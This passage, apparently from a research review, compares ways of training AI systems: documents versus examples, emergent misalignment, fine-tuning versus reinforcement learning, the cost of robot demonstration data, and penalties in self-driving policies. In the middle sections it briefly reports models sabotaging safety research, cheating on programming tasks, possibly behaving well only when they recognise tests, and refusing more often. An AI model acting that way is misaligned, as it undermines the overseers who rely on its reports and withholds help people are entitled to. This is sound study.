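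In another experiment, the documents covered the whole charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The model followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. Much of the improvement had apparently come from examples in the documents rather than from explanations.

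Examples that leave out a rule can even make a model less likely to follow it. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents about its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that demonstrated four of the rules and never used four others. After about 1,000 examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the demonstrated rules in 91% of the test problems that called for them, up from 76%. Its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%, and in a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, use of those four fell from 48% to 9%. A prohibition learned from documents might weaken in the same way if the examples never included a situation where it applied, though Baines and colleagues did not test this directly.

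Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. A result counted as a success if the documents and the cheese transcripts together shifted the model's values by more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six passed clearly, one passed marginally and five failed. They call the effects "small and inconsistent". However, most of their own results come from a single training run per condition, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones they used.

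Developers have also reported different results on whether the benefits last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. According to Baines and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training and did not clearly improve conduct in more realistic tests. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, and neither has repeated the other's experiment, so it is unclear why their results differ.

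### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

The cheese models needed documents to extend a narrow preference to other subjects, but sometimes a model does so without help. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

One explanation is that a model has learned from its pre-training text to imitate many kinds of character. Insecure code could come from an assistant that writes bad code but is otherwise decent, or from one that does not care about harming people. Both fit the examples, and training may more easily turn the model into the second. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this explanation. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns could make a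 model misbehave more widely. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same time as they learned to cheat in their training tasks.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, review this work and add their own test. They fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on a medical test fell by 0.35, as one would expect, but its score on a set of alignment questions unrelated to medicine also fell, by 0.46.

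The reason for the bad behaviour seems to affect how far it spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wichers and colleagues, who found that models told to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave later without being told to. If the instruction explains the bad answer, the examples are no longer evidence of a bad character. Like the cheese experiment, this shows that the same answers can teach different things depending on what else the model reads. Using wrong answers to show a model what to avoid is a separate technique, but these results suggest that such answers should be clearly labelled.

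### Rewarding good conduct instead of showing it

If narrow bad conduct spreads to other situations, the same might be true of good conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this idea in work published in June 2026, using reinforcement learning instead of examples of good answers. The model wrote its own answers to synthetic conversations, and training made it more likely to give answers that met criteria written for each conversation. The criteria reflected 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants brighter lights on 620 working robots before a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet's software just for appearances.

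These conversations made up only 5% of the training. The new model scored higher than a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used for training, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

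In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded answers for general helpfulness and following instructions. They found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared. This suggests that the model needed information about which responses to difficult situations were good, not just exposure to those situations. Rewriting the answers in the Claude advice set added the same kind of information.

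Jagadeesh and colleagues looked into some less flattering explanations:

- The new model might simply refuse more. It did, in 23.9% of the test questions compared with 13.2% before, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. But on questions where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.
- It might recognise tests and behave well only there. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real use of OpenAI's products, which is harder to recognise. The new model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The researchers accept that recognising tests may still account for part of the overall gain.

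The model also resisted training on bad medical advice better than one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Its medical score fell by 0.31, almost as much as the other model's, but its score on the alignment questions fell by only 0.07. This does not show that the beneficial conversations were responsible, because the other model lacked all of the reinforcement learning, not just the 5%.

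OpenAI, like Anthropic, was testing its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat some of the tests because they were internal. The experiments also do not show that rewards teach values better than examples do, because they compare different rewards and do not include a model fine-tuned on good answers to the same conversations. In both these experiments and the Claude experiments, training in one kind of situation improved conduct in quite different ones when the training signal concerned the quality of the judgement.

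### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Many researchers had expected reinforcement learning to generalise better, largely because of Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model to combine four playing cards into a sum that makes 24, with the jack, queen and king all counting as 10, then tested it with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, the model learned to follow a route using compass directions, and the test asked for "left" and "right" instead. The instructions always stated the rule in force. Success under the new rules changed as follows:

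| Task under new rules | At the start | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Route described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Route shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The route figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. Reinforcement learning never reduced performance, although it improved performance on the card game only a little. It also needed some initial fine-tuning to teach the model the answer format. The conclusion spread widely, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as clear.

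Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and then looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In Sokoban, the model had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the new instructions asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead. When Lin and colleagues gave the model the new instructions but had the program accept only the old words, the model's success rate was close to normal. The model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction on how to answer, which had never changed during training.

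This resembles the robot policies that fetched the usual object regardless of their instructions, and more varied examples again helped. When Lin and colleagues used random words for the four moves in each training example and explained those words in the instructions, the fine-tuned model handled new instructions. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped it solve harder puzzles than any it had trained on. Combining the two methods matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tasks.

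A second objection concerns the amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually has a model attempt each question several times (eight in their study), while fine-tuning gets one correct answer per question. They trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one answer per question, but came close when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when the researchers also included the wrong attempts, and did better still when a tenth of the answers came from a different model.

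Neither reply shows that examples can replace reinforcement learning altogether, because reinforcement learning had produced the demonstrators in both cases. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task, and most of the best answers in the work by Hou and colleagues also came from such a model. Both groups could also use a program to discard or count wrong answers to sums and puzzles, but no program can check in the same way whether advice to a frightened patient was kind.

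Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on written reasoning from two different sources. The models learned to reproduce one source more accurately, but training on it led to worse results on new problems. Low training loss was therefore an unreliable guide, as it was for the driving policies that copied the last action. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance on other subjects can fall early in training and recover later, so a short experiment may wrongly suggest that fine-tuned models only memorise. They also measured safety, which most of this debate leaves out, and found that fine-tuning on long worked solutions made their models better at reasoning in other subjects but less safe.

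## What does it cost to gather demonstrations, and what does each further one buy?

*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that teleoperating a robot arm through one demonstration of a simple task takes about 48 seconds, including the time to put the objects back. At a wage of $40 an hour, each demonstration costs about 53 cents. The total cost grows because a household robot needs many tasks recorded in many homes, and because some of the situations it must handle correctly are rare.

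### The bill for one usable hour

Most of an operator's working time produces no data. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour. In *LEGS* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, one operator took 90 minutes to record 50 episodes of about 30 seconds each, or about 25 minutes of data.

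The following bill assumes a wage of $40 an hour and a robot station that costs $50,000. Both numbers are invented:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Two people, 14 minutes of recording per person-hour | $171 |
| Failed takes | The team discards one take in six | $34 |
| Checking and labelling | One hour of work per recorded hour | $48 |
| Equipment | The station yields 290 usable hours a year for five years | $34 |
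| Total | | about $290 |

The labour in this example comes to about $250. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates $290 for labour alone in North America, or $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. That estimate is a calculation done with a language model, not a record of what anyone paid, and the paper proposes a cheaper alternative. For China, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour (roughly $75 to $150), but warns that such figures come from secondary sources and show only the order of magnitude.

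The rate of failed takes in the table comes from DROID, a dataset recorded by 13 institutions. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports 76,000 successful takes and roughly 16,000 failures. The equipment at each station includes a robot arm with a gripper, three stereo cameras, a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers, a laptop and a desk on wheels. Before recording in a new place, the operator has to move all this, then position and calibrate the cameras.

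Expensive equipment records for only a small part of the day. A state-backed centre in Beijing, which The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* describes as China's largest robot school, has 100 humanoid robots and produces 29,000 hours of data a year, or less than an hour a day per robot. The centre has received 200 million yuan of investment so far. Over five years at the present output, that is about 1,400 yuan per hour of data before wages, which is more than the Chinese estimate for the whole cost. This may overstate the cost, because output may rise and some of the money may have gone into the centre's simulation system. But public support probably hides some of it. The Shanghai authorities, for example, gave the robot maker AgiBot the premises for its collection site rent-free, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Today, *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing*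 (2025).

Checking demonstrations takes several rounds. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes how a team at AgiBot first tries out each task and writes a standard for it. Operators then record demonstrations, software looks for missing frames, and annotators compare every episode with the standard and describe it in words. The team also trains a policy on a small batch to see how it behaves. One policy kept pausing before it moved because the operators had paused too, so the team changed the operators' instructions and cut the idle frames. Annotation has since become more detailed. For a 2026 dataset, AgiBot labelled the task, each step, the skill involved and the position of each object in the image.

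*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites an evaluation in which methods that were good at spotting bad demonstrations did not necessarily produce better policies. Methods like DAgger also need the demonstrator to stay available during training, which adds hours that tables of recorded data don't include.

### From 350 hours to a million

The largest collections have grown about 3,000-fold in hours since DROID, but they no longer record the same thing:

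| Collection | Year | Hours | Episodes | How people recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 2022 | | 130,000 | Teleoperation, 13 robots over 17 months |
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | 76,000 | Teleoperation, 50 people and 18 robots over 12 months |
| π0 | 2024 | about 10,000 | | Teleoperation, seven types of robot |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | 1,001,552 | Teleoperation, over 100 robots |
| GEN-0 | 2025 | 270,000 | | Thousands of recording devices and robots |
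| DreamDojo | 2026 | 44,000 | | First-person video of people |
| GEN-1 | 2026 | over 500,000 | | Mainly wearable pincers |
| DYNA-2 | 2026 | over 1 million | | First-person video of people |

DROID and Google's RT-1 date from a period when each robot had its own operator and produced a few minutes of data at a time. DROID's 18 robots averaged less than 20 hours each over the year, but the dataset covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings because operators typically changed scenes after 20 minutes of recording. Later in 2024, Physical Intelligence reported about 10,000 hours of data for its π0 model.

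AgiBot built a 4,000-square-metre site for collecting demonstrations, with imitation homes, shops, restaurants, offices and workshops. Reuters found about 100 robots and 200 operators there, working 17 hours a day. If every robot recorded throughout those hours, the site would produce the 2,976 hours of AgiBot World in two days. The published set may be only part of what AgiBot collected, but the Beijing figures suggest that each robot also spends only a small share of its day recording. Episode counts need care too, because AgiBot's totals imply an average of 11 seconds per episode, although the paper calls about 30 seconds typical.

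Datasets grew to hundreds of thousands of hours because companies began collecting demonstrations without a robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, with more than 10,000 added each week, nearly 30 times the hours in the whole DROID dataset. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* put the total at half a million hours. Much of this comes from what *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands", pincers that people wear while they do manual work. *DreamDojo* (2026) and the DYNA-2 model go further and use video of ordinary human hands. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that DYNA-2 had learned from over a million hours of such video. The figures from Generalist and Dyna are the companies' own.

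### Paying people to write

Text demonstrations are cheaper because they need no equipment and nobody has to reset a scene. About 40 contractors helped produce a fine-tuning set of roughly 13,000 prompts with written answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. If each answer took 20 minutes and labor cost $40 an hour, both invented figures, 13,000 answers would cost about $170,000.

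Demonstrations cost more when the work is harder. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. If each example takes an hour, 13,000 of them would cost nearly $2 million. Checking them adds to the cost, since only another expert can do it.

Demonstrations written by a model cost a fraction of this, and training may require fewer of them if they explain the reasons for good conduct. But the advice that Claude wrote for Anthropic's experiments worked well only after Claude revised it using the company's constitution. People wrote that constitution, so some of the human work moved from writing examples to writing the constitution.

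### A danger met once in 10,000 hours

Suppose that once in every 10,000 hours of washing up, a child reaches into the sink just as the robot starts to pour boiling water. A designer wants 100 recordings of what a person does then. If m is the average number of hours between encounters, n the number of recordings and w the hourly wage, the expected cost is

n × m × w = 100 × 10,000 × $40 = $40 million,

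for a million hours of work. At 48 seconds each, 100 demonstrations of each of 1,000 everyday tasks would take about 1,300 hours and cost $53,000. The single danger costs 750 times as much as all the everyday tasks together.

One hundred is not a large number either. The general manager of a Chinese training centre says in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data.

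If encounters happen at random, the chance of recording none in h hours is exp(−h / 10,000). Applied to the collections above, this gives:

| Recordings | Hours | Expected encounters | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 0.035 | 97% |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 0.3 | 74% |
| The Beijing centre, one year | 29,000 | 2.9 | 6% |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 27 | practically 0 |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 |

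These numbers are too high for the training centres, where the real rate is probably close to zero, because no children play in a warehouse where trained operators fold the same T-shirt all day. Careful demonstrators also keep the child away from the sink in the first place, which makes the emergency rarer and more expensive to record.

The same hours of recording can capture several different dangers. If 100 independent dangers each occur about once in 10,000 hours, a team can expect to need about 52,000 hours to see every one at least once. The cost therefore depends largely on the rarest danger and rises less than proportionally with the number of dangers. If the rarest occurs once in 100,000 hours, 100 recordings of it cost $400 million.

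The obvious way to save money is to stage the event. If a staged take needs five minutes, 100 takes need just over eight hours. Staging works well for a jammed gripper or a slipping cup, but badly for anything that could hurt the actor. Nobody should put a child's hand under a kettle to collect data. A team could use a doll, but the robot might then learn to stop for dolls, just as a cloned driver learned to brake for the dashboard light. Staging also changes the operator's behaviour. Someone who knows that a hand is about to appear will be ready for it, so the recording won't show them noticing it.

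### Conduct that nobody can demonstrate

Some behaviour is missing from recordings because the equipment prevents it. AgiBot's virtual-reality controllers can put a robot's five-fingered hand into only a few preset positions. To record finer movements, the operator has to wear a motion-capture system that tracks each finger. Rudin (2026) adds in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns from those movements. Rudin runs a company that trains robots in simulation instead, but the criticism fits what AgiBot found about pauses.

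Even with better equipment, people cannot demonstrate tasks that exceed human ability, so demonstrations are limited to what the best demonstrator can do. No operator can catch a falling cup through a delayed video link, steer a robot with six arms, or write out a proof that nobody has found. In these cases, a designer can still specify what success looks like and let the machine practise, as in reinforcement learning.

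Demonstrations also can't show restraint in using a power that no human has had. Countless recordings show how to behave with ordinary human abilities, but nobody has ever been able to read every message in a company within a minute, so nobody has shown when doing so would be wrong. A machine with that power would have to extrapolate from people who never had the chance to abuse it, and paying for more demonstrations would not produce a relevant one.

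### More places or more repetitions?

The benefit of further demonstrations depends on where they are recorded and with which objects. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trial runs on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Once each place or object had enough demonstrations, further ones made almost no difference. By spreading demonstrations across many places and objects, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings.

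*AgiBot World Colosseo* notes that the study covered only a few simple, single-step tasks. Later results from larger collections are consistent with the study's main lesson. Policies trained on AgiBot World did better than policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, an older pool of data from many laboratories, even with only a tenth as many hours of data. The researchers attribute this to the quality of their recordings. In tests of six tasks at four locations, Khazatsky and colleagues found an average gain of 20% from DROID over methods that relied on existing large datasets.

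Generalist compared recordings from several suppliers and concluded that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. In one comparison, mixing two types of recording from the same supplier gave a prediction error about 3% higher than using either type alone. But the mixture did better on a second measure, which penalises actions unlike the ones people took, so which data is better can depend on what the designer measures.

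The operator's skill also matters. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares cloned policies trained on recordings from two better and two worse teleoperators. The policies that learned from the worse pair took longer to finish, as the operators had. Pooling all four operators' recordings required more demonstrations, even when the robot had more time. The study converts such differences into pay. In a hypothetical case where a team needs three demonstrations from a weaker operator to match two from a stronger one, the weaker operator is worth at most two thirds as much per demonstration.

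For total volume, Generalist fits the error L on a task to the amount of pretraining data D with a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D_c and α are constants for the task. A small α makes improvement expensive. If α is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data, but if α is 0.2, it takes 32 times as much. The error here is the difference between predicted and recorded actions, and the failures of driving policies that copied the last action show how misleading that can be. Generalist also reports success on real robots, which rose with the amount of pretraining.

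Dyna's results show more directly what the next hour is worth. A commentary by topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, lists the company's scores on 14 tasks after some additional training on robot data. The last column divides each gain by the hours it took:

| Hours of human video | Average score | Gain per 1,000 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0.9 points |
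| 100,000 | 45% | 0.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 0.009 points |

First-person video in China costs an estimated 100 to 200 yuan an hour. At that price, the last eight points would cost between $13 million and $27 million, though Dyna may have paid more or less. One company's test of 14 tasks is also limited evidence for a general law.

The average also hides sudden improvements on individual tasks. When the task was turning a key in a lockbox, the model scored zero with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of data, then 90% with a million. Anyone who had stopped at 100,000 hours would have concluded that more data does not help with this task. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model's ability to avoid a particular danger will improve gradually, as the average does, or suddenly, as it did on this task.

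Much of the benefit of a large collection of demonstrations is that each new task then needs fewer of them. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success over ten tasks after the model had seen a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, success rose to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, and the company describes skills learned from one example as brittle. It compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

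That comparison suggests that new demonstrations can only bring out what the model learned from earlier recordings, which may include many ways of opening jars but few emergencies. GEN-1.5 also does things that nobody showed it. After training on putting a block into an open bowl, it encountered a bowl covered with a sheet of paper and removed the paper. Generalist presents this as useful improvisation, and it was, but people sometimes cover a bowl for a reason, and five minutes of recordings with open bowls cannot show whether the robot may uncover one.

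### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that a large language model trains on, and said that robotics has nothing comparable. That is 876 million hours of reading day and night, while the largest robot collection in the table above has a little over one million hours.

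Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, gave figures of similar size in 2026. He estimated that practical robots need at least tens of millions of hours of data, and perhaps hundreds of millions, while the world had several hundred thousand hours of good recordings of physical interaction. Yao also runs a platform that supplies such data, so he has an interest in a large estimate. China had 64 training centres in operation in April 2026. If each recorded as much as the one in Beijing, together they would record about 1.9 million hours a year. At that rate, ten million hours would take more than five years, and 100 million would take more than 50.

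Roboticists disagree about whether a shortage of data still limits the field and what to do about it. Generalist said in 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data", citing the size of its collection and the thousands of hours it was adding each week. Rudin estimates that there is less than 1/100,000 as much teleoperation data as language and vision models use. He thinks hiring more operators cannot close the gap, because somebody has to record a task again when a shelf moves or a door handle differs slightly. He would replace most demonstrations with trial and error in simulation. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work.

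Rudin's argument is too strong, because Lin, Hu and colleagues found that policies trained in enough different places can handle new ones without new demonstrations. The 100,000-year figure also has a weakness, since it compares the sizes of two datasets without establishing how much data a robot needs. An hour of video differs from an hour of reading in its content and in how much of it is repetition. A robot that starts from a language model also gets some of its knowledge from text, such as the fact that boiling water burns.

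For rare dangers, where people record demonstrations matters more than how many hours they record. Ten million hours of folding laundry in a warehouse would do more to close Goldberg's gap than 10,000 hours in homes with small children, but might teach a robot less about scalding.

### Recording without a robot

The first savings came from cheaper controls. According to *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026), RoboTurk let people steer robots with their phones, while GELLO and ALOHA have the operator move an inexpensive copy of the robot's arm by hand. All three systems still need a robot for every recording.

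With the Universal Manipulation Interface, a person carries a hand-held gripper with a camera and does the task anywhere. One Chinese estimate puts such recordings at $0.60 to $1.20 per episode, and the data are close to the form a robot with the same gripper needs. Khazatsky and colleagues note that the camera records only what is in front of the wrist and that a human arm can make movements the robot's arm cannot. A wrist camera pointed at a cup may miss a child approaching from the side, so the recording could show that the person stopped pouring but not why.

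Ordinary video saves more time. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, one person recorded about 45 minutes of demonstrations per working hour and finished each task faster than a teleoperator, which produced 214 episodes per person-hour, compared with 38 for teleoperation. But a video contains no robot actions, so software has to work out how the hand moved and translate that into commands for a different body. The video also doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a common compromise that starts with a large amount of human video, adds some tens of hours of matched human and robot recordings, and finishes with a little teleoperation on the target robot.

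Video of people at work has one safety advantage over a training centre, which is that real kitchens contain real hazards. A million hours of video would cost $15 million to $30 million at Chinese prices and include about 100 encounters with the child at the sink, though somebody would still have to find them. The footage would also include people who were careless but had no accident, and nothing in it would mark them as bad examples. Rudin reports that companies recruit mainly in lower-wage economies for this kind of filming, so the recorded habits may differ from those of the households that buy the robot.

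### Demonstrations from a simulator

A simulator has a high fixed cost and a low cost per demonstration. If a system costs F to set up and c per demonstration, and a human demonstration costs h, the simulator becomes cheaper after F / (h − c) demonstrations. *Real2Sem2Real* needs one minute of human filming and about 25 minutes of computing, then produces a demonstration every 3.6 seconds. Since a teleoperated one takes 48 seconds, it breaks even on time after 1,560 / 44.4, or about 35 demonstrations. Other systems from 2026 report similar thresholds:

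| System | Main cost at the start | Demonstrations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| *Real2Sem2Real* | 26 minutes | about 35 |
| *DREAM*, easier task | 36 minutes | 73 |
| *DREAM*, harder task | 95 minutes | 168 |
| *SUN* | $7 for training, on average | 16 to 57 |
| *PyRUA-DataFarm* | $21 for a language model's work, on average | 10 to 37 |

The thresholds for *DREAM* (2026) and *Real2Sem2Real* are measured in time, and those for *SUN* (2026) and *PyRUA-DataFarm* in money, at assumed prices. Varying appearance takes especially little time. In *LEGS*, rendering 50 recorded episodes under one more set of visual conditions took six minutes of computing, whereas an operator would have needed another hour and a half. Quantity can also make up for some lack of realism. *DREAM* compared 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task with up to 1,000 generated ones on a physical robot, and enough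 generated data gave better results than teleoperation on both tasks.

The savings shrink as tasks get harder. The planner that supplies *DREAM* with its first demonstrations succeeded every time on the easy task but only 62% of the time on the harder one, where its episodes were also 2.7 times as long. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, the cheapest of six model and software combinations accepted episodes in which the robot moved faster than its joints allow. Its low price also depends on running the rendering software on rented machines. At one commercial service's published price, rendering a single episode would cost $12 to $63.

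A simulator can easily repeat rare dangers. A child who reaches into a sink of hot water once in 10,000 hours can do so in every simulated episode, and nobody gets burned. But the designer first has to think of the child, decide what the robot should do, and program the simulator to score a hand in hot water as worse than a wet sleeve. By then the designer has already stated the prohibition that the demonstrations were supposed to convey, and the simulated episodes mainly teach the robot the movements for obeying it. A danger that nobody thought of will be missing however long the simulator runs, while a camera in a real kitchen might record it by accident.

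## Do failures, corrections and penalties teach what demonstrations leave out?

A program can turn a recording of safe driving into an example of dangerous driving, without putting anyone in danger, by moving the car half a metre towards a parked van. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, tried this in 2018 after finding that copying people did not produce a good driver. Later driving research has compared demonstrations with other signals, including penalties, pairs of good and bad paths, and synthetic crashes.

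### Crashes made from safe driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 30 million examples of real driving, or roughly 60 days at the wheel. Other software turned each scene into a map viewed from above, with a box for every vehicle and pedestrian, so the network did not have to interpret camera images. It predicted where the car should be at ten moments over the next two seconds, and a separate controller steered the car. Even with this help, a network that only copied drivers would get stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street.

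The recordings contained no collisions. Bansal and colleagues argued that the idea of avoiding them was therefore only implicit in the data and would not generalise well. They made three changes:

1. *Shifted trajectories.* A program moves the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turns the car by up to 60 degrees, and fits a smooth curve back to the original end point. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or leave the road, which the researchers allowed on purpose. Each shifted example counts a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network does not learn to swerve.
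2. *A collision loss.* For every square of the map, the network gives a probability B that the car will cover it. Another number, O, is 1 if a different road user occupies the square and 0 if not. The loss is the average of B × O over the whole map. A similar loss penalises leaving the road.
3. *Hiding the past.* In half of the examples, the network sees the car's present position but not its recent path. This discourages it from simply repeating the last action.

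The collision loss needs the shifted trajectories. The recorded trajectories never touch another vehicle, so once the network's predictions are close to them, B × O is almost zero everywhere and the network learns nothing more from the loss. The shifted trajectories keep producing overlaps for the loss to penalise.

To find out which changes mattered, the researchers added them one at a time and ran each version in simulation, with 20 scenarios per test. All the versions hid the past path in half of the examples, so the comparison does not measure the effect of that change:

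| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane from off course |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never |
| Shifted trajectories added | Hit it about half the time | In the slower half of scenarios |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road added | Hit it about half the time | In the slower half of scenarios |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always |
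| The same, with imitation switched off in a random half of examples | Hit it 10% of the time | Always |

Adding the penalties did not stop the network from hitting the parked car, probably because the two losses conflict when a shifted path runs through the car. The imitation loss rewards following the path, while the collision loss penalises it. Turning imitation off removes this conflict. Halving the weight of imitation everywhere gives the same average balance as turning it off half the time, but it did not solve the problem, so how the two losses were combined mattered as well as their relative strength.

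The last version was sometimes too aggressive in passing a slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. It also predicted people's recorded driving less accurately than the pure copy did, although it drove far better. In a simple check of whether it responded to the right causes, it behaved correctly in 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign. The researchers also used it to drive a real car, but judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

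### Simple penalties in difficult traffic

ChauffeurNet learned from penalties without practising. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let a policy drive in a simulator and learn from the consequences. They had more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, which they cut into ten-second segments. In the simulator, the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. Training maximises

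expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions,

where λ sets the strength of imitation. In situations that the recordings cover, both terms guide the policy. In unfamiliar ones, the reward does most of the work.

The reward consists of two penalties. The first is d − 1 when the nearest vehicle is less than a metre away, where d is the distance in metres, and zero otherwise, so passing a vehicle at 40 centimetres gives −0.6. The second is zero while the car is at least a metre inside the edge of the road, and falls steadily to −2 when the car is a metre outside it.

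A car parked well away from everything scores zero, the highest score this reward allows, so most of the incentive to keep moving came from imitation. A policy trained on the reward alone still drove, but it covered only 71% of the recorded drivers' distance, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one scenario it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

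All the methods did best when they trained on the most difficult tenth of the data, with these results:

| Training signal | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures in all scenarios | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

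A failure here is a ten-second run in which the car hits something or leaves the road. The headline reduction of more than 38% is a fall in the failure rate from 4.21% to 2.59%. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. Across all scenarios, the combined method failed slightly more often than imitation with practice, though the difference is within the margin of error. The reward evidently helped most where good recordings were scarce.

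Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of 40 failures from each of these two methods. The combined method clipped other objects 8 times, compared with 16 for imitation with practice, and left the road twice, compared with 8 times. The reward penalises both events directly. But the combined method had 7 collisions after the car strayed into a wrong lane or merged badly, while imitation with practice had none, and the reward did not cover lanes. Other vehicles also hit the car 15 times under the combined method, compared with 6, perhaps partly because vehicles that replay a recording cannot brake to avoid it.

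The penalty also ranks bad outcomes, whether or not anyone intended it to. Under the published formula, a car loses 1 point per step for touching another vehicle, at any speed, and 2 points per step for being a metre off the road. A car forced to choose between a brief collision and an equally brief trip across an empty verge would lose fewer points by colliding.

### The tempting path next to the safe one

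A penalty can also work by comparison. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, train a policy on pairs of paths, one good and one bad. They object that the usual imitation loss measures only the distance from the human path. If the human driver stops behind a queue, this loss penalises stopping a metre earlier and a metre later equally, though only the second may hit the car in front.

Their policy chooses from 8,192 standard trajectories. A simulator scores each one as

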